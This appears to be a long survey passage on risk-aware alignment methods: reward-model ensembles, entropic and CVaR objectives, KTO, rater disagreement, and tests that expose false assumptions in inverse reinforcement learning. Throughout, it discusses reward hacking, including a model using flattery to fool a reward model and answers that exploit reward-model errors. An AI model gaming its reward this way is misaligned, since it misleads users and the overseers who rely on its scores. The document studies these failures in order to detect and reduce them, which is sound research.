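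The reward model approximates the raters' judgements, and training can exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this over-optimisation in 2023, using a second, stronger reward model to represent human judgement. The two models' scores diverged as training went on. Over-optimisation commonly leads to flattery and needlessly long answers.

The same thing happens without any training in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a wrong answer that the reward model overrates.

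Researchers have proposed several kinds of caution in response. Some concern errors in the reward model, some concern the chance that the language model happens to give a bad answer, and some describe the raters' attitudes to gains and losses.

### Ensembles of reward models

A single reward model gives one score and no indication of how reliable that score is. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to one factual answer about who created Superman. Such a group of models, called an ensemble, can serve as a rough sample from a reward posterior.

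In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared three ways to turn an ensemble's scores into one number: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The multiple was a setting to tune. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula, the entropic risk measure:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

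The expectation is over the possible scores of one answer. The formula approaches the mean score as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks to 0. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², it gives exactly $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with the multiple fixed at $1/(2\beta)$.

In the derivation, an adversary chooses new probabilities for the ensemble's members to minimize the average score plus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. Suppose eight of ten members score an answer 2 and the other two score it −3. At β = 1, the adversary's best move is to raise the combined probability of the two low-scoring members from 20% to about 97%. This lowers the average score to −2.87, and adding the penalty of 1.45 gives the answer a final score of about −1.42.

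| β | Entropic formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −2.60 | −7 |

The mean is 1 and the minimum is −3 at every β. The variance rule approximates the entropic formula well at β = 4, but at β = 0.25 it gives −7, far below any member's score. Dividing by nine instead of ten when estimating the variance would give −7.9. The entropic formula never goes below the lowest member's score.

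Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles because the entropic formula depends on finer details of the distribution's shape, which can't be estimated from a few members. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a relative error of about 71% for five members. The entropic formula also tends to come out too high in small samples. For example, if one reward model in twenty would detect a flaw in an answer, an ensemble of ten has a 60% chance of including none that would.

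They use the same β for the adversary and the penalty on drift only for simplicity, and acknowledge that the two weights have different roles and need not be equal. So the formula replaces one free setting with a default level of caution that a designer may still have reason to change.

### What an ensemble can miss

None of these rules helps when all the members make the same mistake. If the raters tended to prefer longer answers, all ten reward models might learn to overrate length. If they all gave a long, empty answer a score of 2, the mean, the minimum, the variance rule and the entropic formula would all return 2. Eisenstein and colleagues warned in 2023 that the members of an ensemble can fail in the same ways, and found that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is too small or its members too similar.

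The ensemble's disagreement can also be meaningless. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so each member's scores for a prompt can include an arbitrary constant. As with policies P and Q, these constants can change which answer has the higher minimum score across the ensemble, but not which has the higher mean. Before comparing members, a designer can remove the constants by choosing a fixed answer to the prompt and subtracting each member's score for it from all that member's scores for the prompt.

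These rules also apply caution to each answer separately, whereas BROIL applies it to the average return of a whole policy. The minimum can therefore come from a different reward model for each prompt, just as step-by-step worst-case planning used a different reward function for sand and for gravel. This makes the per-answer rules more pessimistic, but they are much easier to use in training because the designer only has to replace the reward model's score.

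### Why averaging can favour uncertain answers

Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version of the formula, with both minus signs removed:

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}}(x,y)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

It comes from a Bayesian account of RLHF in which each answer is either "optimal" or not, with a probability of being optimal proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward is uncertain, the natural Bayesian step is to average this probability over the possible rewards. Because the exponential function curves upwards, a high score raises the average more than an equally probable low score reduces it.

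For the disputed answer with eight scores of 2 and two of −3, the optimistic formula gives 1.78 at β = 1. An answer that all ten members scored at 1.5 would have a higher mean, but the formula would rank it below the disputed one. Training would then move the language model towards answers that some members overrate.

The optimism comes from averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over the ensemble, which amounts to averaging the weights that each member's own ideal policy would give to the answer. If a designer averages the original training objective instead, there is no such optimism. That objective is linear in the reward, so its average depends only on the mean score, just as a risk-neutral learner plans for the posterior mean.

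### Caution about the model's own answers

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt well nine times and offensively the tenth. Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) addressed this with risk-averse fine-tuning, which uses CVaR to improve a model's worst answers instead of its average answer. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended this to a single model that takes the degree of caution as an input, so a user can adjust the caution without retraining.

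In one test, a small 70-million-parameter model had to complete film reviews as positively as possible, and a sentiment classifier scored the results between 0 and 1.

| Training | Average over the worst 20% of answers | Average over the worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| for the worst 10% only | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| for the worst 90% only | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| one model with adjustable caution | 0.67 | 0.90 |

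The adjustable model roughly matched models trained separately for each level of caution. Standard deviations over five training runs were around 0.25, so only the figure of 0.29 stands out clearly.

In the two-level objective, this is a CVaR for $H$ with a single reward function, so $L$ has no effect. It doesn't protect against errors in the reward model, and it can make their effects worse. Suppose a model can either answer honestly, scoring 3 or 8 with equal probability for an average of 5.5, or use a flattering formula that fools the reward model and always scores 5. Training on the average score favors honesty, but training on the worst 10% of answers favors flattery, because the worst honest answers score 3 and the flattering ones still score 5.

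Liu and colleagues acknowledge that optimising a learned reward model may lead to reward hacking. As a partial check, they used a separate language model to compare the adjustable model's answers with the untrained model's. It chose the adjustable model's answers almost every time on the two tasks about harmful and toxic text, and 76% to 90% of the time on the film reviews, depending on the level of caution. Liu and colleagues suggest that people evaluate the answers too.

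The objective applies the CVaR to the regularised reward, which is the score minus the drift penalty for each answer, $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Under the best policy for ordinary RLHF, this reward is the same for every answer to a given prompt, because higher scores come with exactly offsetting penalties. Its CVaR therefore equals its mean, which is already as high as possible. So if the language model could represent any policy and training were perfect, the same policy would be optimal at every level of caution. The differences in the experiments must come from the limits of real models and training, and they might shrink with larger models.

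### The raters' attitudes to gains and losses

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds prospect theory into the training objective. It is the closest counterpart to modelling a demonstrator's attitude to risk. KTO uses answers labelled desirable or undesirable, without comparisons or a separate reward model.

The method treats the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ as an implied reward, which is high if training has made the answer more probable. It compares this reward with a reference point $z_0$, the average drift from the reference model, and gives a desirable answer the value

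$$v=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r-z_0)}}.$$

For an undesirable answer, the sign of $r-z_0$ flips. The designer can also give the two kinds of answer different weights, to represent people who care more about losses than gains.

The curve is S-shaped, so it implies risk aversion about gains and risk seeking about losses. With β = 1, a sure gain of 1 has a value of 0.73, while an even chance of gaining 0 or 2 has a value of 0.69. A sure loss of 1 has a value of 0.27, while an even chance of losing 0 or 2 has a value of 0.31.

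But in KTO, the designer chooses one curve for all the raters rather than inferring this attitude from them. Lazzati and Metelli's result on certain outcomes suggests that the labels couldn't reveal much about the raters' attitudes to risk anyway, because a rater who judges a finished answer isn't facing a gamble.

In practice, the curve mainly affects which examples influence training. It is nearly flat at both ends, so answers with very high or very low implied rewards have little effect. This can limit the effect of wrong labels, since an example that conflicts strongly with the rest may be largely ignored. However, KTO doesn't keep a distribution over reward functions, so it can't be more cautious where the labels don't determine the reward. If most raters mistakenly approve of a false answer, a model trained with KTO will learn to give it.

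### Disagreement among raters

Even a real spread in the scores may reflect disagreement among people rather than a lack of data. The ten scores, eight of 2 and two of −3, could come from ten reward models that need more data, or they could reflect a population in which four people in five like an answer and the fifth finds it offensive. More data would narrow the spread in the first case, but in the second it would only make the estimate of the spread more accurate.

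A standard reward model can't distinguish disagreement between raters from inconsistency in each rater's choices. If 80% of raters always prefer one answer and 20% always prefer the other, the Bradley–Terry formula fits a difference of about 1.39 between the scores. It fits the same difference if every rater has an 80% chance of choosing the first answer. With enough comparisons, every member of an ensemble will learn this difference, so the ensemble can show almost no uncertainty about a very controversial answer.

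Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2023, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one score. A wide range fits a controversial answer better than any single score does, because such an answer often beats good answers and often loses to poor ones. In one experiment, some raters judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Ranking answers by the low end of the predicted range made the reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers when the prompt was a jailbreak, which is a prompt that tries to get around a model's safety training.

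The width is still ambiguous, because an answer that confuses raters into choosing almost at random produces a similar pattern. Asking the same people to rate the answer again would help, because those who disagree with each other would mostly repeat their choices, while those who were confused would often change them.

The remedy depends on whether the spread comes from ignorance or disagreement. If it comes from ignorance, the company can collect more comparisons. If people disagree, choosing the answer with the best low-end score gives priority to those who object most, and the company must defend that choice as a decision about fairness. Where no third party would be harmed, it could also give different users different answers.

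### Training with a variance penalty

Banerjee and colleagues tested a method that multiplies the usual penalty on drift by the variance of an answer's score. The model then moves less towards uncertain answers. If two answers have the same mean score and the reference model gives each with 50% probability, but their variances are 1 and 4, the best policy under this objective gives the less uncertain answer about 74% of the time. (The closed-form solution printed in the paper is correct only when every answer has the same variance, but the training algorithm doesn't rely on it.)

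They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with an ensemble of ten reward models, and used a larger reward model outside the ensemble as the true reward. They ran the standard method and the variance-aware method 80 times each. The variance-aware method gave more consistent results, with a variance between runs of 0.012 instead of 0.076. Only 5% of its runs ended up worse than the reference model, compared with 29% for the standard method. The mean true reward did not differ significantly, at 0.34 with the variance-aware method and 0.31 with the standard one.

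The experiments with two newer models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, provide weaker evidence. A large language model, acting as the judge, simulated a diverse population and gave each text a range of scores, which was wider when people were likely to disagree. The range therefore represents simulated disagreement among raters, not ignorance about the reward. Its midpoint also served as the true reward, so the judge couldn't be wrong on average. The risk of ending up below the reference model fell in all six combinations of model and judge, though in one only from 48% to 41%. In that case, the risks imply that the reference model scored about 29.2 out of 100, barely different from the 29.21 and 29.25 that the two methods reached.

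Part of the improvement could come simply from a heavier penalty on drift. As printed, the standard algorithm gives this penalty a weight of 1, while the variance-aware one uses the variance as the weight. A range of scores from 40 to 60 has a variance of 33, which would hold the model close to its starting point and make the runs more alike. When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the scale from 1–100 to 1–10, which also reduces the variances, the method's advantage in consistency fell from a factor of 4.5 to 1.8. They attribute the drop to smaller differences in uncertainty between answers. Comparing the method with a uniformly heavier penalty would show which explanation is right.

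The main text reports no test of whether the ensemble's spread was larger where its scores were further from the true reward. The theory assumes that it was. It also assumes that errors are independent from one answer to the next, so it doesn't cover a shared bias towards long answers.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers in best-of-N

Yu and colleagues measure uncertainty without an ensemble. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then use its error on a new answer as a sign that the answer is unfamiliar. Best-of-N sampling selects the answer with the highest score after subtracting a multiple of this error. They trained the small network only on GSM8K and also tested it on harder maths problems (MATH-500) and on a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). These are the accuracies with 512 candidates:

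| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| reward model minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

These results support pessimism more directly, because success here means a correct final answer. The penalty helped on all three sets, including two that the small network had never seen. But on the harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best, because subtracting a penalty doesn't fix a reward model that unreliable.

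A familiar answer can also be wrong, because if a model usually makes the same mistake, that mistake would count as familiar. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place and moved a short, correct, properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Some of the gain may come from selecting properly formatted answers.

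Larger versions of the small network predicted the reward model's features more accurately but led to slightly lower accuracy on GSM8K. Choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have given a worse result. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger versions also became good at predicting the features of unusual answers, so their errors no longer distinguished those answers from ordinary ones.

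### Mean, minimum or variance rule

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compared their own reward model, InfoRM, with all three ensemble rules. They trained language models with each method, and GPT-4 judged the answers in pairs. The table shows InfoRM's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses on prompts that test harmlessness, so a lower number means a stronger opponent.

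| Language model | Ensemble mean | Ensemble minimum | Mean minus variance | One reward model with a drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 42.5 | 32.8 | 40.5 | 6.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 41.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 | −2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.5 | 36.7 | 31.3 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7 | 35.7 | 36.5 | −8.1 |

Among the ensemble rules, the minimum worked best for the two Llama models and the plain mean worked best for the other two, so pessimism had no consistent advantage. The ordinary drift penalty with a single reward model did better than any ensemble on these prompts, but worse than all three ensemble rules on prompts that test helpfulness. The comparison is indirect because the ensembles were never compared head to head.

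Miao and colleagues also checked whether unusual answers were the ones that exploited the reward model. For all four language models, the answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were far from the normal ones in InfoRM's internal representation. They report that this pattern didn't appear in a standard reward model, whereas Yu and colleagues got useful warnings from the features of one. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the teams measured distance differently and on different tasks, but they suggest that a warning signal needs testing for each reward model.

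### When conservative training seems to backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution at one stage of training can lead to more reward hacking at the next. They first trained three versions of Qwen3-14B on a fixed set of comparisons, each with a different strength of the penalty on drift (β = 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38). For this they used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model without a separate reward model. They then trained each version further on maths problems, using the mean score of three reward models as the reward.

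The measure of damage adds up how much faster the reward model's score grew than the language model's real accuracy. As the initial penalty increased, this measure rose from 31.1 to 43.0 and then 145.8. The ensemble's average spread also rose, from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09, even though the more conservative models' answers were closer to the reward models' training data.

This evidence is weak for several reasons. With only three settings, the damage would increase in the same order as the penalty one time in six by chance, so the paper's claim of statistical significance can't be right. The second stage also used a heavier drift penalty for the more conservative models, so the three runs differed in more than their starting points. The explanation relies on conservative training making the model's answers less varied, but the appendix proof implies the opposite, and the measured variety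 was almost the same in all three models.

The measure may have produced the ordering. It divides both the score and the accuracy by their starting values, adding a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. For the least conservative model, the gap between the two fell as low as −3 million, about what would result if the model answered no problems correctly at the first check and about 36% at a later one. If the starting accuracy was zero, any later correct answers would make the gap hugely negative. The total counts only positive gaps, so it would leave out most of the reward hacking in that run.

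Even if the result holds up, it concerns a penalty for moving away from a reference model, not caution about the ensemble's disagreement. The second stage maximised the ensemble's mean and only measured its spread. Sahoo and colleagues say that the spread followed the damage more closely in the more conservative runs, but they describe the correlations only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest".

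## Wrong conclusions about safety and the tests that expose them

A car that slows down on ice and a car that drives around unfamiliar paving both look careful, but they may be following different rules. Someone who sees only the behaviour can easily expect it to carry over to situations where it won't. Five such expectations are especially tempting, and each holds only under conditions that an evaluator has to check.

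### Copying a careful person

A learner that copies a careful person will not necessarily be careful on unfamiliar ground. Suppose the car copies the driver's caution on the ice by judging every option by its worst 5% of outcomes. Keeping its speed then scores −90 and slowing down scores 4, so it slows down. On the red paving, each option has a certain outcome once the reward function is fixed, so her caution makes no difference and the car crosses, just as a risk-neutral learner would.

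A careful person may even leave the learner with more doubt, because if she avoids every hazard, her recorded trips contain few choices that show how bad she considers each one. Good planning can hide preferences in a similar way. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example of a rational driver who behaves the same way whether she prefers high or low speeds. A short-sighted driver's behavior depends on her preference, because one who wants speed starts to pass on the right without thinking ahead. The learner can therefore find out more from the worse driver, if it knows she is short-sighted.

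The expectation is correct if the recordings include her behaviour near red paving. The single detour described earlier raised the probability of "keep off" to about 53%, enough for even a risk-neutral car to go round the paving. Without such recordings, the designer has to add caution about the reward function.

### Avoiding the tail without avoiding accidents

Brown and colleagues consider it sensible to optimise only the CVaR in highly risk-sensitive domains such as driving and medicine. But a BROIL car that does this can still have accidents. If the reward for a skid is known to be −90, the car keeps its speed on the ice at every α and skids on about 50 of every 1,000 trips.

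Uncertainty about the reward doesn't necessarily change this. Suppose the posterior allows the value of a skid to be anywhere from −70 to −105. Under the worst of these reward functions, keeping speed is still worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 105 = 4.25 on average, which is more than 4. A car that plans for the worst reward function therefore still keeps its speed and skids on average once in twenty trips.

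The posterior over reward functions also depends on an assumed chance of a skid. If the real chance is 8% and a skid is worth −90, keeping speed is worth only 2, so the car should slow down. Checking reward functions in the tail of the posterior would not reveal the error, because it is in the transition probabilities.

A designer can make the car avoid accidents by applying a CVaR to outcomes or by setting a direct limit, such as a skid on at most 1% of trips. A large enough penalty for skidding would also make the car slow down on this road, but the size needed depends on the chance of a skid. The penalty has to exceed 110 if that chance is 5%, and 290 if it is 2%.

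### A low bound and a high loss

A policy can have a low VaR bound on its loss and still be bad, because the bound depends on what the learner assumes about the demonstrator. The driver who dislikes gambles, for example, pays a toll of 6 to avoid a 10% chance of a crash that would cost her 40. A learner that assumes that she is risk-neutral and that she makes no mistakes infers that a crash would cost her more than 60.

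Now the learner has to choose between a certain crash and a detour with a penalty of 50. It takes the detour, which is the better option under every reward function in its posterior. Every sampled loss is therefore zero, and so is the VaR bound. The crash's true penalty is 40, so the true loss is 50 − 40 = 10. Raising α doesn't help, because no sample has a higher loss.

Allowing for mistakes barely changes the result. With the Boltzmann model at β = 0.5, a uniform prior on crash costs from 0 to 1,000 and five recorded tolls, the probability that a crash costs less than 50 is about 0.005%. The bound is still zero at any α a designer would normally use.

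In this case, the learner at least errs toward avoiding crashes. The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose another driver takes the icy short cut instead of paying 6, although a crash would cost her 90. She likes gambling with losses: if a loss of $x$ feels like $x^{0.8}$, the short cut feels like a loss of 3.7 on average and the toll like 4.2. A learner that assumes she is risk-neutral concludes that a crash costs less than 60. If it must choose between a certain crash and a detour costing 70, it chooses the crash. The bound is again zero, but the true loss is 90 − 70 = 20.

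Both bounds fail even though neither driver makes mistakes. The bounds would be trustworthy if they used a roughly correct model of each driver's attitude to risk. For example, after five tolls, the joint posterior over rewards and attitudes assigned a probability of about 48% to a crash cost of 40, so the 0.95-VaR of the loss from taking the detour at 50 is 10, which is correct.

A wrong reward function leads to a loss only when it changes a decision, though. If the detour had a penalty of 30, the first learner would correctly take it whether the penalty for a crash was 40 or 400.

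### How much damage a wrong model of the person can do

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters in practice whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the reward function. Two groups of researchers have reached rather different conclusions about this.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Differences that don't affect the ranking of any policy, such as the scale of the rewards, don't count. They ask how far a person may depart from the assumed model before this distance can exceed a given limit.

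For the Boltzmann model, the condition requires the person to behave exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person with a slightly different reward function would. The risk-averse driver doesn't behave this way. If she judges a gamble by the average of its worst 20% of outcomes, a 10% chance of a crash is as bad for her as a sure cost of 20, so she acts like a risk-neutral person for whom a crash costs 200. A 50% chance is as bad as a sure cost of 40, so she acts as if a crash cost 80. When a crash is certain, she acts as if it cost 40, so no single crash cost makes the risk-neutral model right at all three probabilities.

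Skalse and Abate also prove that some very small errors can be serious. If the learner's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the learner can't guarantee that its inferred reward is at a distance of less than 0.5 from the true one, under any of the standard models of behaviour. This is because a reward function can contain large rewards that cancel out only when those values are exactly right.

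Suppose a driver finds a safe trip on the ice thrilling and values it at 100, while a skid is worth −900. If she believes the chance of a skid is 10%, the ice is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0 to her, and she is indifferent between it and a road worth 0. But suppose the real chance is 11%. A learner that uses the correct figure, and assumes she does too, infers from her indifference that the ice is worth 0 at 11%. With her actual rewards, it is worth −10. If both rewards were ten times as large, she would still be indifferent, but the learner's error would be 100. If instead a safe trip were worth 0 and a skid −40, one percentage point would change the value of the ice by only 0.4.

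Their result about small changes in behaviour, that no continuous model can guarantee a distance below 1, sounds even worse, partly because it ignores the scale of the rewards. At β = 0.5, a person who prefers one of two roads by 0.02 takes it 50.25% of the time. If she preferred the other by 0.02, she would take the first 49.75% of the time. Her behaviour is almost the same in both cases although the rankings are opposite, but choosing the wrong road would reduce her reward by only 0.02.

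Assuming the wrong β does no harm by this measure if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, because the learner still infers the right ranking of policies. This doesn't contradict the failure Brown and Niekum found at β = 50, because their demonstrator's random actions didn't depend on how much was at stake, so no value of β described her exactly. Skalse and Abate also assume that the learner sees the person's exact policy, whereas Brown and Niekum's learner had only a limited number of demonstrations.

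Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also prove that with continuous actions, a tiny change to the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But they are more optimistic. Their proof constructs a person whose behaviour differs from the model at precisely the actions in the dataset, which they think is unlikely in practice.

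Their positive result is a bound on the average squared error in the reward parameters θ:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the learner's estimate of the reward parameters and $\theta^*$ is their true value. The KL divergence is between the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ and the model's prediction $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the states she visits. The number $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards at a rate of at least $c$ as the reward parameters change. If this holds, a better model of the person gives a tighter bound on the error.

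The experiments used simulated people who underestimated the randomness of the world or cared too much about the near future. The tasks were small grids with an unknown value for reaching a goal, and a lunar landing game with an unknown landing pad position. Ten real people were also recorded playing the landing game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the learner's model came closer to people's real behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

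These results are reassuring for tasks like those tested. But each task had only one unknown number, which leaves little room for large rewards that cancel each other out. The experiments with human data also improved the model by moving it directly towards a policy fitted to the players' recordings, which is an unusually reliable method.

The bound doesn't help much with the driver who pays tolls. At β = 0.5, she pays the toll of 6 about 99.9% of the time, while the risk-neutral model with the correct crash cost predicts 27%. The KL divergence is large, about 1.3. The curvature is also very small, because once a crash is expensive enough, making it more expensive hardly changes the probability that she pays. If crash costs lie between 40 and 100, the risk-neutral model alone limits $c$ to about 0.00026. The bound then allows a typical error of about 100, which is more than the 60 between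 the lowest and highest possible crash costs.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the squared distance between reward parameters, since two reward functions can be close by this measure and still rank policies in opposite ways. They also object to the assumption that a single reward function fits the data best. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. The two papers are compatible, because Skalse and Abate study guarantees that must hold for every reward function, while Hong and colleagues mostly study average errors under extra assumptions. A designer with a few unknown weights and demonstrations at several different odds can probably tolerate small modelling errors, but a designer who must learn a separate reward for every state and outcome has no such reassurance.

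Chan and colleagues simulated what can happen when the error isn't small. They modelled several biases, including pessimism and loss aversion, and measured how much probability the learner gave to the true reward function. Treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior. The demonstrations can mislead the learner, as in the toll example, where five tolls reduced the risk-neutral learner's probability for the true crash cost of 40 from 50% to 1.5%.

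More encouragingly, they found that a learner could do better by modelling the right type of bias, even if it got the degree wrong. In the toll example, suppose the learner assumes that the driver averages the worst 50% of outcomes, when she really averages the worst 20%. It then infers from the toll of 6 that a crash costs more than 30. This is less informative than it could be, but it doesn't exclude the true cost.

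### When two kinds of caution add up

Even if a person's caution and the learner's own caution each make a car safer, together they can make the learner pay more to avoid a crash than the risk justifies. Suppose the learner again assumes that the toll-paying driver is risk-neutral, and its prior rules out crash costs above 100. After one toll, its posterior for the crash cost is uniform from 60 to 100, with a mean of 80 and an average of 98 over the worst 10%. A learner that plans for the worst 10% therefore pays up to 9.8 to avoid a 10% chance of a crash, although the true expected cost of that risk is 4.

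Most of the excess comes from the misreading, which raises the figure from 4 to 8. Caution about the reward function adds the other 1.8. Whether 9.8 is too much by the driver's own standards depends on how risk-averse she is. If she averages the worst 60% of outcomes, she would accept at most 6.7, but if she averages the worst 20%, she would accept up to 20.

Misreading the driver's attitude to risk and also planning for the worst 10% can be dangerous when avoiding one harm means risking another. Suppose the only alternative to the ice is a road with a known 6% chance of an accident that costs 150, for an average cost of 9. A learner that misread her attitude but planned for the mean would estimate the cost of the ice at 8 and take it. If it read her attitude correctly and placed the crash cost between 30 and 50, its estimate would be only 4.9, even when planning for the worst 10%. If it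 both misreads her and plans for the worst 10%, its estimate rises to 9.8 and the car takes the other road. That road's expected harm is more than twice that of the ice. A driver who averages the worst 20% of outcomes would also prefer the ice, which costs 20 by that measure, against 45 for the road.

A designer can make this worse by adding the driver's attitude to risk to the rule for evaluating outcomes without removing its effect from the inferred rewards. If the driver averages the worst 20% of outcomes, the learner would treat the 10% chance of a crash as a sure cost of 49, while she treats it as a sure cost of 20. The two kinds of caution work well together only if the learner first separates her attitude to risk from her crash cost. The designer can then add caution about whatever is still uncertain.

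### Caution that disappears after the trials

A car that was cautious throughout its trials may later stop being cautious. At α = 0.95 and with no weight on the mean, a BROIL car goes round the red paving as long as the probability of "keep off" is above about 0.3%. In the Boltzmann model with β = 0.5, a person who thought crossing was worth −90 would almost never cross, so if the driver crosses once, the probability of "keep off" falls far below 0.3%, and the car crosses too from then on.

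This is how the method should work if she treats red paving as road. But suppose she crossed the square at six in the morning, when it was empty, and the learner's features record only the colour of the ground. The car will then cross at noon, when the square is full of people. The trials were accurate when they took place, but the posterior has changed since.

More data alone doesn't reduce caution about outcomes. A car that evaluates driving on ice by the worst 5% of outcomes slows down after ten recorded trips and still does after ten thousand, unless its estimate of the skid probability or the rewards changes.

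Caution that comes from misreading the driver can grow with more data. In the example with crash costs of 40 and 70, the risk-neutral learner is 70% sure of the wrong answer after one toll and 99.98% sure after ten. An engineer who saw the car become more careful might conclude that it was learning.

A designer who wants to keep some caution about the paving can set a minimum probability for "keep off". With a minimum of 1%, the car keeps going round however often the driver crosses the paving. That loses 6 on every trip if the paving is really road, so the minimum makes sense mainly for features that the recordings describe poorly. With or without a minimum, an evaluator needs to repeat the trials after every substantial update.

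### Four tests

An evaluator can tell which kind of caution a car has by testing it on both the ice and the red paving. The payoffs and probabilities are the same on both, but only the ice involves chance.

**A known gamble.** The evaluator gives the learner the reward function and puts the learner on the ice. If the learner slows down, it is cautious about outcomes.

Supplying the reward function matters because a risk-neutral learner that wrongly inferred a value of −120 for a skid would also slow down. An evaluator who can't replace the inferred rewards can change the odds of a skid instead. The risk-neutral learner with the exaggerated penalty keeps its speed once the chance of a skid falls below 4.6%. A learner that uses the correct −90 and averages the worst 5% of outcomes keeps its speed only below 0.3%, so in a trial at 2%, only the second learner would slow down.

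In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) use a similar principle to choose questions for people. Their method looks for situations likely to reveal parts of an expert's attitude to risk that earlier demonstrations left unclear. In experiments, it learned faster and with less variance.

To test the car on an unfamiliar feature without chance, the evaluator puts it in front of the red paving. A car that goes round is cautious about the reward function. It is worth checking before the trial that the posterior contains both readings, because if the learner's features don't distinguish red paving from asphalt, the posterior will show no uncertainty about the paving and the car will cross it.

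In the **more demonstrations** test, the driver crosses the paving, the learner updates its posterior, and the evaluator repeats both trials. The car should stop being cautious about the paving but remain cautious on the ice. As a control, the evaluator can add demonstrations from a motorway with no red paving. If those change the car's behaviour at the square, something other than evidence about the paving is affecting it, such as the number of posterior samples.

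**Refitting under another risk attitude.** The evaluator repeats the inference on the same demonstrations with a different assumption about the driver's attitude to risk. With the single toll of 6 and a prior on the crash cost from 0 to 100, a crash costs between 60 and 100 if she is risk-neutral. If she averages the worst 20% of outcomes, it costs between 12 and 100, with a mean of 56. The evaluator then offers the car a choice between a certain crash and a detour costing 65.

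The table shows what each of the four rules predicts. Here the CVaR covers the worst 5% for the ice and the paving, and the worst 10% for the crash cost.

| Outcomes | Reward functions | Ice with known rewards | Red paving | Paving after she has crossed | Certain crash or detour, before and after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean | mean | keeps speed | crosses | crosses | detour, then crash |
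| CVaR | mean | slows down | crosses | crosses | detour, then crash |
| mean | CVaR | keeps speed | goes round | crosses | detour both times |
| CVaR | CVaR | slows down | goes round | crosses | detour both times |

The decision in the last column stays the same under a CVaR because the largest crash penalties are about equal in both posteriors. But for a detour with a penalty of 50, the 0.95-VaR bound on the loss rises from 0 to about 34 after refitting, so the assumption isn't harmless. An evaluator should therefore compare the bounds as well as the decisions.

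The same check also exposes the dangerous error of underestimating the crash cost. For the driver who took the ice, the risk-neutral posterior for that cost runs from 0 to 60. If a loss of $x$ feels like $x^{0.8}$ to her, her choice is consistent with any crash cost up to 107, so it rules out no value in the prior, which runs from 0 to 100. The bound on the loss from accepting a crash instead of a detour costing 70 then rises from 0 to 25, which exceeds the true loss of 20.

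Refitting shows how much the result depends on the assumed attitude to risk, but it usually can't show which attitude is right, because several can fit the same behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that two utility functions can fit perfectly and still assign very different values to the same policy. An evaluator who uses one fitted function to score the car "as the driver would" could therefore be badly wrong.

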